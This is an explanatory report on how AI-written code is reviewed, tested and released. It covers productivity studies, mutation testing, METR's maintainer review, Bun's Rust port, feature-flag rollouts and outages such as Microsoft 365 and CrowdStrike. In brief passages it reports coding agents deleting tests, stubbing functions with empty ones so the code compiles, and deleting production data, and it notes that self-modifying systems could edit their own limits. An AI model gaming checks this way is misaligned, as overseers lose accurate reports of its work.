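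The slower reviews fit with Chen and Stratton's results. The bug figure is harder to use. If it means total bugs, bugs per merged pull request fell by nearly half. But a newer Faros analysis of 22,000 developers found 54% more bugs per developer, according to the investor Tunguz. The two figures don't form a trend because the reports cover different kinds of teams. FeatBit's *AI Coding Is Faster. Why Is Shipping Still Hard?* explains that the earlier report covers teams moving from low AI use to high, while the newer one covers teams that already used AI heavily and went on to use it more.

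None of these analyses assigned AI tools at random, and the teams that use AI most may differ from the rest in other ways. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the analytics company GitClear showing that daily AI users produced around four times as much raw output as people who didn't use AI, but only about 12% more than they themselves had produced a year earlier. Most of the fourfold difference therefore came from who the daily users were. GitClear's Bill Harding says part of the 12% has the same cause. Studies that compare the same developers or firms before and after they adopted AI therefore deserve more weight.

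### Much more code, a few more releases

If people still have to review and release what agents write, a large increase in code should produce a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and records of their AI use. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't, and compared the two groups afterwards.

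Commits, which are saved sets of edits, rose by 40% with autocomplete tools. The cumulative rise reached 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and 180% with agents that work on their own. The gains were smaller at later stages of development, where the 180% increase in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, a team needs the two in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, where extra frames are useless without more wheels. At very high values, either can do the other's job. At 0.25, if AI work became 10% cheaper relative to human work, a company would use only about 2.5% more AI work per hour of human work.

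To see what this does to output, suppose a team depends equally on AI work (A), which writes the code, and human work (H), which covers deciding, reviewing and releasing. Both start at 1. Economists' standard formula for two such inputs, with an elasticity of 0.25, is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If AI work rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human work stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. Even with unlimited AI work, it would never exceed 1.26. But if people also do just 10% more, output goes up to 1.36. If the two inputs could replace each other perfectly, the same 180% increase in AI work alone would have raised output to 1.9. The equal weights are only for illustration, though the 24% gain happens to be close to the 30% that the researchers found for releases.

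muratbuffalo (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a blog post about the paper, is sceptical of economists imposing neat production stages on software work and prefers Amdahl's law. This is a rule from computing which holds that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part took. For example, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose 1.3 times, coding must have taken about 36% of the time to begin with. This gives much the same picture with fewer assumptions.

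The number of releases is an imperfect measure of output. One release can contain two changes or two hundred, so a team could deliver much more without releasing more often. Some of the extra code may not have reached users yet. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total use didn't rise. People have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the apps improved.

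Review also can't explain the whole gap. An article from O'Reilly lists product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, compliance, infrastructure and release processes as causes of delay, and these would all remain if a team stopped reviewing its agents' code. Some engineers blame releasing changes in large batches more than they blame review.

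## What do automated tests and continuous deployment catch?

As people read a smaller share of the changes they merge, they rely more on the automated pipeline. Its tests catch changes that break behaviour someone has specified. Continuous deployment catches nothing extra by itself, because it only releases changes that have passed those tests. But it releases them in small batches, so when something goes wrong, fewer recent changes could be the cause.

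### From build to production

The shop's pipeline starts when the developer opens the pull request for the new discount function. It runs the quickest checks first, so a simple mistake stops the run within a minute or two. The times below are rough, and a large program can take much longer.

| Step | Faults it can catch | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Build | code that won't compile, missing libraries | seconds to minutes |
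| Type checks | values of the wrong kind, such as text in place of a number | seconds to minutes |
| Unit tests | wrong results from one function on its own | seconds to minutes |
| Integration tests | parts that work separately but not together | minutes to an hour |
| Security scans | leaked passwords, known dangerous patterns, libraries with published flaws | minutes |
| Staging | wrong settings, failed database changes, slow pages | minutes to days |
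| Deployment | a new version that doesn't start or respond | minutes |

Type checks cover even the lines that no test runs, but they don't check whether a number is correct. If the discount function returns a price in dollars and the checkout expects cents, the change passes the type check because both are numbers. A unit test that expects dollars passes too. An integration test that buys a pen through the real checkout fails, because the customer pays about a cent for it. An integration test could also catch the refund service's separate copy of the old rounding rule, if it buys something with two discounts and then returns it.

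Articles from O'Reilly and the consultancy Thoughtworks both argue that AI-written code tends to pass unit tests and then fail when it runs with the rest of the system. Neither gives figures. The claim is plausible, though, because an agent working on one function may never see how other services rely on it.

A security scan looks for code patterns that have caused security problems before. It usually misses an online shop's page that shows one customer another customer's orders, because whether that is an error depends on the shop's own rules about who can see what.

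Staging is a copy of production that no customer uses. The team can simulate a sale there and discover that a function queries the database once per item, but only if somebody thinks to simulate one. A bug that lets two customers redeem the same voucher at the same instant is harder to catch, since a test might run thousands of times before two checkouts overlap in the wrong way. After deployment, a gradual rollout can limit how many customers encounter a fault that tests and staging missed.

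### "Spend $50, get $10 off"

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer that somebody wrote down. Suppose the marketing staff ask for an offer called "Spend $50, get $10 off". They mean that an order of exactly $50 qualifies. The coding agent takes it to mean more than $50, and writes both the function and its tests:

```python
def apply_offer(total):
    if total > 50:
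        return total - 10
    return total

def test_apply_offer():
    assert apply_offer(60) == 50
    assert apply_offer(50) == 50   # exactly $50, so no discount
```

Both checks pass, and together they run every line of the function, so its test coverage (the share of lines that tests run) is 100%. The second check looks careful because it covers the boundary, where mistakes are common. A programmer who later corrects `>` to `>=` will see the test fail and may conclude that the correction is wrong.

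A second agent could write the tests from marketing's request without seeing the code. Those tests would catch coding mistakes, but the second agent may well misread the request the same way, especially if it runs on the same model. O'Reilly's article recommends that people write the tests for AI-assisted code, particularly for boundary conditions. Writing down that an order of exactly $50 should cost $40 takes a minute and forces somebody to ask marketing what they meant.

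An agent that can edit tests can get past a failing test by changing or deleting it. In his foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Gene Kim lists silently deleted tests among the problems he has seen with AI. A team that stops reading its agents' code therefore has good reason to keep reading their changes to existing tests.

### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool creates a "mutant" by making one small change to the code, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and then runs the tests. A failing test kills the mutant, but if every test passes, the mutant survives and the tests evidently don't check that behaviour. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding any that behave exactly like the original code.

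Suppose the agent had tested only the $60 order. A tool might make three mutants of the function, changing `>` to `>=`, 50 to 51, and `total - 10` to `total + 10`. A $60 order still costs $50 under the first two, so those survive and the score is one in three. A developer who sees that the `>=` mutant survived has reason to ask what should happen at $50.

The agent's second check fails on the `>=` mutant, which raises the mutation score to two in three. But that mutant is the version of the function marketing wanted, so the score rose because the tests rejected correct code. Mutation testing can show that a check is missing, but not that a check expects the wrong result. It is also slow, because the tool has to rerun the tests for each mutant.

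Property-based testing widens the range of inputs tested. A programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of random inputs to try to find one that breaks it. Many tools then look for a simpler input that causes the same failure, which makes the fault easier to understand.

A useful rule for the discount function is that the old and new versions must charge the same for any order that the new offers don't affect. The double rounding breaks this rule. A generator that gives each order zero to three discounts at random would produce two-discount orders about a quarter of the time and probably find the fault within seconds. So a bug that rarely affects customers can be easy to find, as long as the programmer lets the generator combine discounts. This rule can't catch the $50 mistake, because the old function didn't have that offer.

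### Passing the tests and getting merged

Even when someone else writes the tests, passing them is easier than satisfying the people who maintain the code. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests that grade each solution automatically. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares those grades with maintainers' judgement. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

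The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so some of their rejections must reflect taste or standards that have changed since. METR adjusted the agents' results for this and still found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. Scores were about as low when METR counted as acceptable any solution that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so objections to final details don't explain the gap.

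That half includes changes that maintainers rejected for poor style, which doesn't harm users today, so it isn't a bug rate. Other rejected changes broke other code or didn't fix the problem, and a pipeline relying on the same tests would have released them. Many more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but maintainers also found more that passed without working properly. With later Claude models, more of the remaining complaints were about code quality alone.

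The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. The agents also had only one attempt each, whereas a developer would normally respond to the reviewer's comments and try again. But METR told the maintainers to ignore whether a change included proper tests, which made acceptance easier. The problems were also small, with human solutions averaging about 17 changed lines.

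Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from a pull request may check for the particular solution its author chose and reject other correct ones. Maintainers in METR's study reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one problem. In a working pipeline, an overly strict test mostly wastes time, but it also gives an agent a reason to rewrite the test.

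### Bun's million new lines

Automated tests suit a port, which moves a program to another language without changing what it does, much better than a new feature, because the old program already defines what the new one should do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, was 535,496 lines of Zig code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to rewrite it in Rust in 11 days. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's product.

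The early steps of a pipeline can matter a lot, as his reason for the move shows. Bun crashed and leaked memory because it used memory after releasing it, released it twice or never released it. Tests find such mistakes only on the code paths they run. Rust's compiler rejects many of them anywhere in the code except in blocks that programmers mark as unsafe, which held about 4% of the new code.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others, which saw only the diff, looked for reasons it was wrong. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some copies replaced the difficult functions with empty ones that compiled. He changed the instructions to stop this, then had the copies work through Bun's existing tests.

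The team had written those tests in TypeScript, so they didn't depend on the language Bun itself was written in. On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he personally checked that they were running.

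The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. At 200 lines an hour, the careful pace in Kemerer and Paulk's study, one person would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, to read it. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original and checked that the AI reviewers were finding real discrepancies, but tests and AI reviewers replaced human review for most of it. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers a year.

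By 8 July 2026 he knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the port and no longer did, and the team had fixed all of them. That is about one per 28,000 lines of the original. The four he describes show what got past more than a million checks:

- One line of code did necessary work inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version that users get, so the feature worked in the developers' version and failed in the released one.
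- An agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original had used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that.
- Some text files with an odd number of bytes made the program crash, because Rust's conversion function refused a leftover byte that the Zig version had ignored.
- A package name appeared on screen with a stray letter "r" at the end.

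The first three bugs are subtle, and each appears only with an unusual build, size or input. In the first and third, the Rust code looked much like the Zig but behaved differently, so a person comparing the two could easily have missed them too.

The count of 19 will probably rise. When Sumner published it, the port was publicly available only as a preview, although Anthropic had been shipping it inside its coding tool, Claude Code, since 17 June. The programmer Willison (2026) supports this account, having found the unreleased version number in his own copy of Claude Code. Three weeks in a popular tool is a substantial trial, but Claude Code uses only some of Bun's features. The team had also begun fuzzing Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, by continuously feeding them generated input. About 100 billion runs had led to around 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

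Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes, so users may still be better off. For a port with this many existing tests, relying on the tests seems to have worked reasonably well. The shop's discount function is only partly similar, because its new offers, unlike its old rules, have no earlier version to match.

### Speed and instability in DORA's surveys

DORA groups its five measures into throughput and instability. Throughput covers change lead time, deployment frequency and failed deployment recovery time. Instability covers the change fail rate and the rework rate, which is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a production incident.

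Failures that need prompt attention are common even by teams' own estimates. DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. About 38% said more than 16% of their changes cause such failures, and more than half said they usually recover within a day.

In DORA's 2024 data, greater use of AI was associated with lower throughput and more instability. In 2025, it was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability (RedMonk, 2025). DORA's explanation is that teams have adapted to the speed, but the systems around them can't yet manage it safely.

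The report says that AI "increases" instability, which is a stronger claim than a survey can support. Teams under pressure to ship quickly may both use more AI and break more things. The survey was also too early to provide much evidence about coding agents, since 61% of respondents never used AI in a mode where it works on its own. The results mostly reflect people using chat and autocomplete, who probably saw the code before committing it.

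DORA also calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth, because the two best-performing groups of teams, about 40% of respondents, did well on both. A team can therefore be both fast and stable, but a particular team might still become less stable if it dropped its reviews, since the fast teams may have better tests or simpler software.

DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI warns of a temporary fall in productivity after a company adopts AI. According to *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT, one reason is that developers need extra time to check the larger volume of code. Testing and change approval also become bottlenecks unless the company expands them.

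Records from test servers suggest that this has happened at some companies. CircleCI (2026), which runs pipelines for other companies, analysed about 28 million pipeline runs from September 2025. Average daily runs rose 59% in a year. The median team's runs rose only 4%, while the busiest 5% of teams went from 6.8 runs a day to 13.4.

Thoughtworks, which sponsored that analysis, adds that the median team ran its pipeline 15% more often on branches and 7% less often on the main shared code. Only 70.8% of runs on the main code succeeded, the lowest rate in five years, and teams took 72 minutes on average to recover from a failure.

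When a run fails under continuous deployment, the pipeline stops a change before it reaches customers. But the change has already been through whatever review the team required, and other releases may have to wait until somebody fixes the failure. Some failures also come from unreliable tests rather than faulty code. Thoughtworks concludes that most of the extra activity never reaches production, but the data don't fully support this, because an agent might run the pipeline five times on a branch before one successful merge.

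### Changes that wait after review

Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, argues that review isn't what slows most teams down. If changes that have passed review pile up before going live, it says, the bottleneck must come later, perhaps in manual testing or a committee that approves releases. It claims that 92% of teams deploy changes in batches and 8% deploy each change independently.

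Octopus Deploy gives no source for these percentages, and it profits when companies decide that deployment is their problem. But DORA's survey makes the general picture believable. Only 22.7% of respondents said their organisation deploys at least once a day, and about 55% deploy less than once a week. Most teams in the second group must be releasing several changes together.

But the conclusion about review doesn't follow. Suppose the shop releases everything it has merged each Friday, review takes one day, and developers finish changes evenly through the week. If the shop dropped review, six in seven changes would still go out on the same Friday as before, and the seventh would go out a week earlier. The average change would therefore reach customers one day sooner, which is the time that review took.

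Octopus Deploy is right when the later step has limited capacity. If the shop's testers can check 20 changes a week and developers merge 30, faster review only makes the testers' queue longer. The answer to Octopus Deploy's question is a large number in both cases, so a team can't use it to tell whether limited capacity is the cause. A team would learn more by checking whether the queue empties at every release.

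Batches also make faults harder to trace and undo. If 30 changes go out on Friday and the checkout breaks, engineers can test a version with half of the changes and keep halving the remaining suspects, which takes about five rounds. Redeploying the old version also removes the 29 changes that worked. A team that deploys each change separately can usually start by checking the latest one. This helps much less with the rounding bug, because hundreds of later changes may have gone live by the time somebody complains about $1.42.

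## How far do feature flags and gradual rollout limit the harm of a bad change?

On its own, continuous deployment would expose every customer to the double-rounding bug at once. Feature flags and gradual rollout reduce the damage because few people run the new code at first and operators can quickly go back to the old code. Both work well against bugs that appear often and that somebody notices, but much less well against rare bugs. Going back to the old code also doesn't return money that customers have already lost.

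### How a flag works

The shop's flag could look like this:

```python
def flag_on(name, customer_id):
    bucket = stable_hash(name + customer_id) % 10_000
    return bucket < settings[name]

def price(order):
    if flag_on("new_discounts", order.customer_id):
        return new_discounts(order)
    return old_discounts(order)
```

A hash function turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Here it puts each customer in one of 10,000 buckets. If the setting is 100, customers in buckets 0 to 99, about 1% of the total, get the new function. When the shop raises the setting to 1,000, those customers keep the new function and another 9% join them. The flag's name is part of the text, so another flag will pick a different 1%, and the same people don't have to try out every change.

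Each server keeps a copy of the settings in memory and refreshes it every few seconds. An operator switches the new function off by changing the setting to 0. The old function is still on every server, so new orders go through it after the next refresh. Redeploying an older build takes longer because the pipeline has to copy it to each server, restart the program and check that it responds, usually a few servers at a time so that the others can keep serving customers.

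A flag is fast because it switches between versions of the code that are already in place. Operators who discover the double rounding therefore can't switch to a corrected function until somebody writes and deploys it. A flag also doesn't help with a fault outside the code it controls, such as a bad upgrade to a library that both functions use.

### Widening exposure in steps

After releasing the function to 1% of customers, the shop might expand to 10%, then 50%, then everyone, waiting at each step. Staff, who get the function first, are a convenient test group but an unusual one. If they get a staff discount, for example, any other offer gives them two discounts, so they will trigger the double rounding far more often than customers do.

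The comparison between old and new code has to cover the same hours, because a sale or a weekend can also change the figures. Crashes, failed requests, response times and memory use show problems within minutes. Completed orders and average prices take longer, and refunds and complaints may take weeks.

The team normally decides in advance how bad each measurement may get before it stops the rollout or returns it to zero users. Strict limits on many measurements also stop good releases. If a team watches 20 independent measurements and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of harmless rollouts will trigger at least one.

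These steps are very effective against a fault that occurs often. Suppose the shop takes 1,000,000 orders a day and the new function fails on one order in 50. About 8 orders an hour would fail at 1% exposure, compared with more than 800 an hour if every customer had the new function.

### How rare a bug can a rollout reveal?

If a bug affects a share p of requests, one request misses it with probability 1 − p. If requests are independent, the chance that n of them all miss it is

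(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The rollout needs about 3/p requests for a 95% chance of at least one failure, because e^(−pn) is 0.05 when pn is about 3.

The double-rounding bug affects one order in 100,000. At 1% exposure, 10,000 orders a day go through the new function, so the chance of at least one wrong price in a day is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. It takes 300,000 orders, or 30 days, for that chance to reach 95%. The table shows how long it takes to reach 95% for other bugs and levels of exposure.

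| Orders affected | 1% exposure | 10% exposure | 100% exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 22 minutes | 2 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 hours | 43 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 300 days | 30 days | 3 days |

The expected number of bad orders is three in every cell, so a team needs the same number of failures at any exposure level before it is likely to see one. Low exposure reduces the number of further failures that occur while people are noticing the problem and reacting to it.

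Noticing the double rounding is the harder part, because a wrong price looks like any other price. Suppose one overcharged customer in 20 complains. The shop then needs to run 6 million orders through the new code for a 95% chance of at least one complaint, which takes 600 days at 1% exposure and 6 days at full exposure. Either way, it can expect to misprice 60 orders first. No company would hold a discount function at 1% for 600 days, so in practice the faulty code reaches all customers.

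Failures that resemble ordinary ones are also hard to detect. Suppose one checkout in 1,000 already fails, mostly because of expired cards, and the new code makes one more in 10,000 fail. If engineers could recognise the new failures, 30,000 checkouts would give them a 95% chance of seeing one. If they could only compare failure rates, they would need about 800,000 checkouts on the new code for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. At 10,000 checkouts a day on the new code, that would take 80 days instead of 3.

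The formula also assumes that every order has the same chance of failing, whoever places it. This can be badly wrong because each customer stays in the same group. If only 50 wholesale buyers ever combine two discounts, there is a 61% chance that none of them is in the first 1%, and keeping the rollout at 1% for longer won't change that.

For a calculation like a discount, the shop can compare the old and new functions on live orders as well as past ones. It charges the old price and records any difference on orders that the new offers don't affect. The double rounding would then show up about ten times a day without anyone paying a wrong price, with a 95% chance of catching it within 7 hours. Nobody has to think of testing combined discounts, so this check is useful for code that no person has read closely. However, it doesn't suit code that takes actions such as charging a card, because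 running both versions would charge customers twice.

### Noticing, finding the cause and undoing

Engineers usually have to notice a fault and find its cause before they can undo it. The longer those two steps take, the less difference a flag makes. If the complaint about $1.42 arrives after six weeks and an engineer takes a day to trace it to the rounding, switching a flag off in ten seconds instead of redeploying in an hour barely shortens the total delay. If the new function breaks the checkout and an alarm goes off two minutes later, an hour's redeployment would make up most of the outage.

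Flags can also help find the cause, because an operator can switch off the most recent flag and see whether the errors stop. This works only if the fault came from a recent change that has a flag.

The rollout system can also fail. Microsoft normally sends an update for its sign-in service, Azure AD, to a test group with no customer data and then to four more groups over several days. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* describes how, in September 2020, a bug in the deployment system sent one update to all the groups at once. Engineers noticed the problem within five minutes, but the automatic rollback failed because the deployment system's records were corrupt, so they had to change the settings by hand. They finished about two and a half hours after the first customer reports, and some services took more than two hours longer to recover.

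### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

In November 2026, Microsoft had the opposite problem with a rollout that had apparently gone well months earlier. Its workplace software, Microsoft 365, includes Outlook, Teams and Exchange Online, which handles Outlook's email. Users' requests first reach gateway servers, which pass them to the right service.

In July, Microsoft began deploying a fix written for these gateways. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of the software, later said that the change went through the normal staged process and rolled out worldwide over several weeks, during which Microsoft saw no problems (Hindustan Times, *Microsoft says bug undetected in data centres since July triggered worldwide outage*). It then ran everywhere for more than three months without affecting users.

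The fix had a bug in how it used locks, which stop two tasks from changing the same data at once. While one task holds a lock, the others must wait, and under heavy load this waiting exhausted a server's processor and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines, whose extra processor cores run more tasks at once. The fix had passed load tests, but those tests focused on weaker machines with fewer cores, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Focusing on weaker machines is normally sensible, since an overloaded system tends to fail at its weakest point.

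Three conditions then coincided. A routing fault in the eastern United States made Teams time out and automatically move its traffic to the gateways that served Exchange Online (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*). Nearly 14% of the gateway capacity was out of service, and North American traffic was approaching its daily peak. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue, but its final report (Microsoft, 2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. Microsoft considers the three conditions together to be within the normal operating range and says they would have caused no disruption without the defect.

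As servers stopped responding, automatic systems sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed in the same way. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive. Once that region had no capacity left, its traffic moved to other regions. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* adds that a separate fault disabled the safeguards that should have contained the failure.

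The outage's start and end times below come from that article, and the other times come from El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the gateways that serve Exchange Online |
| 12 November, 16:20 | the main outage begins |
| 12 November, 19:20 | engineers establish that the problem is missing servers, not a surge in traffic |
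| 13 November, 07:20 | a repair reaches part of the capacity |
| 13 November, 16:10 | the outage ends for users |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Microsoft realised it had a serious problem at about 16:30 UTC, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage*. That was ten minutes into the main outage but about 15 hours after the Teams traffic moved, and scattered servers had been failing in the meantime.

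Finding the cause and preparing a repair took most of the next 15 hours. Engineers tried rolling back recent updates, which is usually the best first step, but this had no effect because the faulty change was months old. They also struggled to share what they knew. IBTimes UK reports that they exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats, while diagnostic data was scattered across several tracking systems.

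Lamanna said that "our normal rollback, flighting, and feature flags were unable to quickly revert the change". Flighting is Microsoft's term for releasing to small groups first. He attributes the failure to the bug's age. The change may no longer have had a flag by November, since many teams remove flags soon after a successful rollout. A flag might not have been enough anyway, because a server that has run out of memory may be unable to fetch a new setting.

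Undoing the change took almost nine more hours. Engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier behaviour, but they had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to use. They returned the servers in groups because, earlier in the outage, waiting traffic had overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back.

IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) lists cancelled operations in British hospitals and disruption to courts and governments, and cites an outside estimate of about $7 billion in losses. Such estimates are rough because some of the lost work is only postponed.

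Microsoft says that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents caused the outage (Castro, 2026, *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means*), so the case is evidence about staged rollouts rather than AI-written code. It shows how the 3/p rule can fail. Under ordinary load, p was practically zero, so more requests would not have revealed the bug. Then the load changed, and most of a region's servers failed within two hours. Spreading the July rollout over three months instead of several weeks would not have helped.

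Realistic load tests on the newest machines would have had a better chance of limiting the harm. So would permanent barriers between groups of servers, because a gradual rollout stops limiting exposure once it is complete. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller and partition the gateway capacity. The company also aims to resolve future worldwide incidents within an hour and, separately, to deploy urgent security fixes within an hour.

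### The flag that Knight Capital used twice

Old flags can be dangerous when nobody maintains the code behind them. Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out the causes in a 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the program. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market, stopping when a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if it ran.

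In 2012, Knight wrote code to take part in a new programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. The developers planned to delete Power Peg and reuse its flag to turn on the new code. From 27 July, Knight installed the new version on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second person checked the work, and on that server the flag still activated Power Peg.

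The new code was deployed in stages over several days but released all at once, when the exchange's programme began on 1 August, so the gradual installation gave no live test of the flag. When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and bought and sold more than 397 million shares.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. The firm hadn't designed these as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Engineers trying to stop the losses then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing a change before finding the cause is often reasonable, but in this case the older version was more dangerous than the new one.

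The same can happen on a small scale to any flag that stays in the code too long. Suppose the shop keeps the old discount function for a year as a fallback and meanwhile moves its tax calculation elsewhere. If nobody tests the old function after that, switching the flag off may give every customer a price without tax. But if the shop removes the flag after Hodgson's week or two, it can't quickly switch back when a late complaint arrives. For code that handles money, there is a good case for keeping the flag for a few months and running the old function's tests on every change until someone deletes it.

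Flags also multiply the number of versions a program can have. Ten on-off flags allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million, so no team can test them all. But most flags control unrelated code and don't affect each other. Hodgson advises testing the settings that production will use, with the flags for the upcoming release both on and off.

A gradual rollout is particularly bad at catching the combinations of features that do go wrong. If the shop turns on two features for independent groups of 1% of customers, only one customer in 10,000 has both, so the combination affects about 100 orders a day. If the two features together misprice one order in 100, the shop misprices about one order a day during the rollout, and 10,000 a day once everyone has both.

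### CrowdStrike's update to every machine

CrowdStrike's security software runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company's report on the July 2024 failure, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), describes two kinds of update. New versions of the program went through a staged release, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files that defined the kinds of attack the program looked for went to all customers at once, because CrowdStrike treated them as content rather than code.

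In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of its program that supplied only 20 values to compare with the 21 fields in one type of detection rule. Until July, every rule of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the program never looked for the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that needed it. The program tried to read past the end of its list of values, and Windows crashed.

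The faulty code had therefore been through a gradual rollout and stayed dormant for almost five months, much like Microsoft's. But the trigger was another release, which CrowdStrike could have staged. Nearly every machine that loaded the new file crashed, so p was close to 1, and a trial on a handful of customers' machines would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of them, about 85,000 would have crashed.

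CrowdStrike withdrew the file after only 78 minutes, but that was too late for many of the machines that had already crashed, because they crashed again on restarting before they could download the corrected version. People had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software to be back online. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files.

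Changing a feature flag adds no code, but it can make a program run code that has never been used in production. Teams should therefore roll out flag changes in steps too, unless they are switching something off in an emergency.

### What no switch undoes

If a shop's new code deletes customers' addresses, switching the code off stops further deletions, but the shop has to recover the lost addresses from a backup. With nightly backups, the shop could lose up to a day of updates.

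Changes to a database's structure, called migrations, can also make it impossible to go back. Suppose the new discount function stores one combined percentage for each customer instead of two separate ones. A customer with 10% and then 5% off now has 14.5%. The old function needs the two original numbers, which can't be recovered from 14.5% because many pairs give the same result. A safer migration adds the new field and keeps filling in the old ones for some weeks. The flag can then switch back to the old function until somebody deletes the old fields.

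If new code writes a password into a log that outsiders can read, the team has to replace the password and find out whether anyone used it. The team can't replace customers' medical details or home addresses if the code exposes those. Someone who receives a payment by mistake may refuse to return it or may have gone bankrupt. Knight had to bear the loss on the shares it had bought and sold by mistake.

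Delays can do permanent damage too. According to IBTimes UK, Microsoft says it eventually delivered all queued business emails, but some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired. During the outage, Microsoft extended the time Exchange Online would keep retrying delivery from 24 to 48 hours, which gave engineers another day before more messages could expire.

Low exposure limits permanent damage only if each request affects just the customer who made it. At 1% exposure, a function that wrongly deletes the current customer's address will harm at most 1% of customers, but one that wrongly deletes the whole address table will harm every customer the first time it runs. Coding agents have already deleted production data. For actions like these, the team has to limit what the code can do. The shop could let the new function hide records but not erase them, and have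 a separate program erase hidden records after 30 days. It could also hold supplier payments for a few hours and require a person to approve any batch much larger than usual.

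## What changes when a system rewrites its own code?

A system that rewrites its own code may also rewrite the limits on what that code can do. Those limits work only if the system can't remove them. A pricing service, for example, might edit the rule that holds large supplier payments for approval, unless the shop keeps that rule where the service can't write to it.

People use the name for four different things. In the table, "outside gate" means a check that a system rewriting its own code can't edit or skip.

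| What does the modifying | What changes | Outside gate |
|---|---|---|
| A program that alters its instructions as it runs | instructions in the computer's memory | only before release, when people check the program |
| A repair system that patches live software | the program in use | varies from none to inspection by experts |
| A coding agent that edits its own tools and prompts | the code around a fixed model | usually a benchmark, but no person |
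| An AI lab whose models write training code | the next model | people who supervise the work |

Programs that alter their own instructions are the oldest of these. IBM demonstrated a computer that could do this in 1948, and early programmers used the technique to save memory. Such programs, including the Linux kernel at start-up, introduce little that is new because people wrote either the alternatives or the rules that generate them. They can still be hard to analyse because the instructions in memory differ from the code a reviewer read. Live repair and self-improving agents go further because they may adopt code that no person has seen.

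### Adopting a change only after a proof

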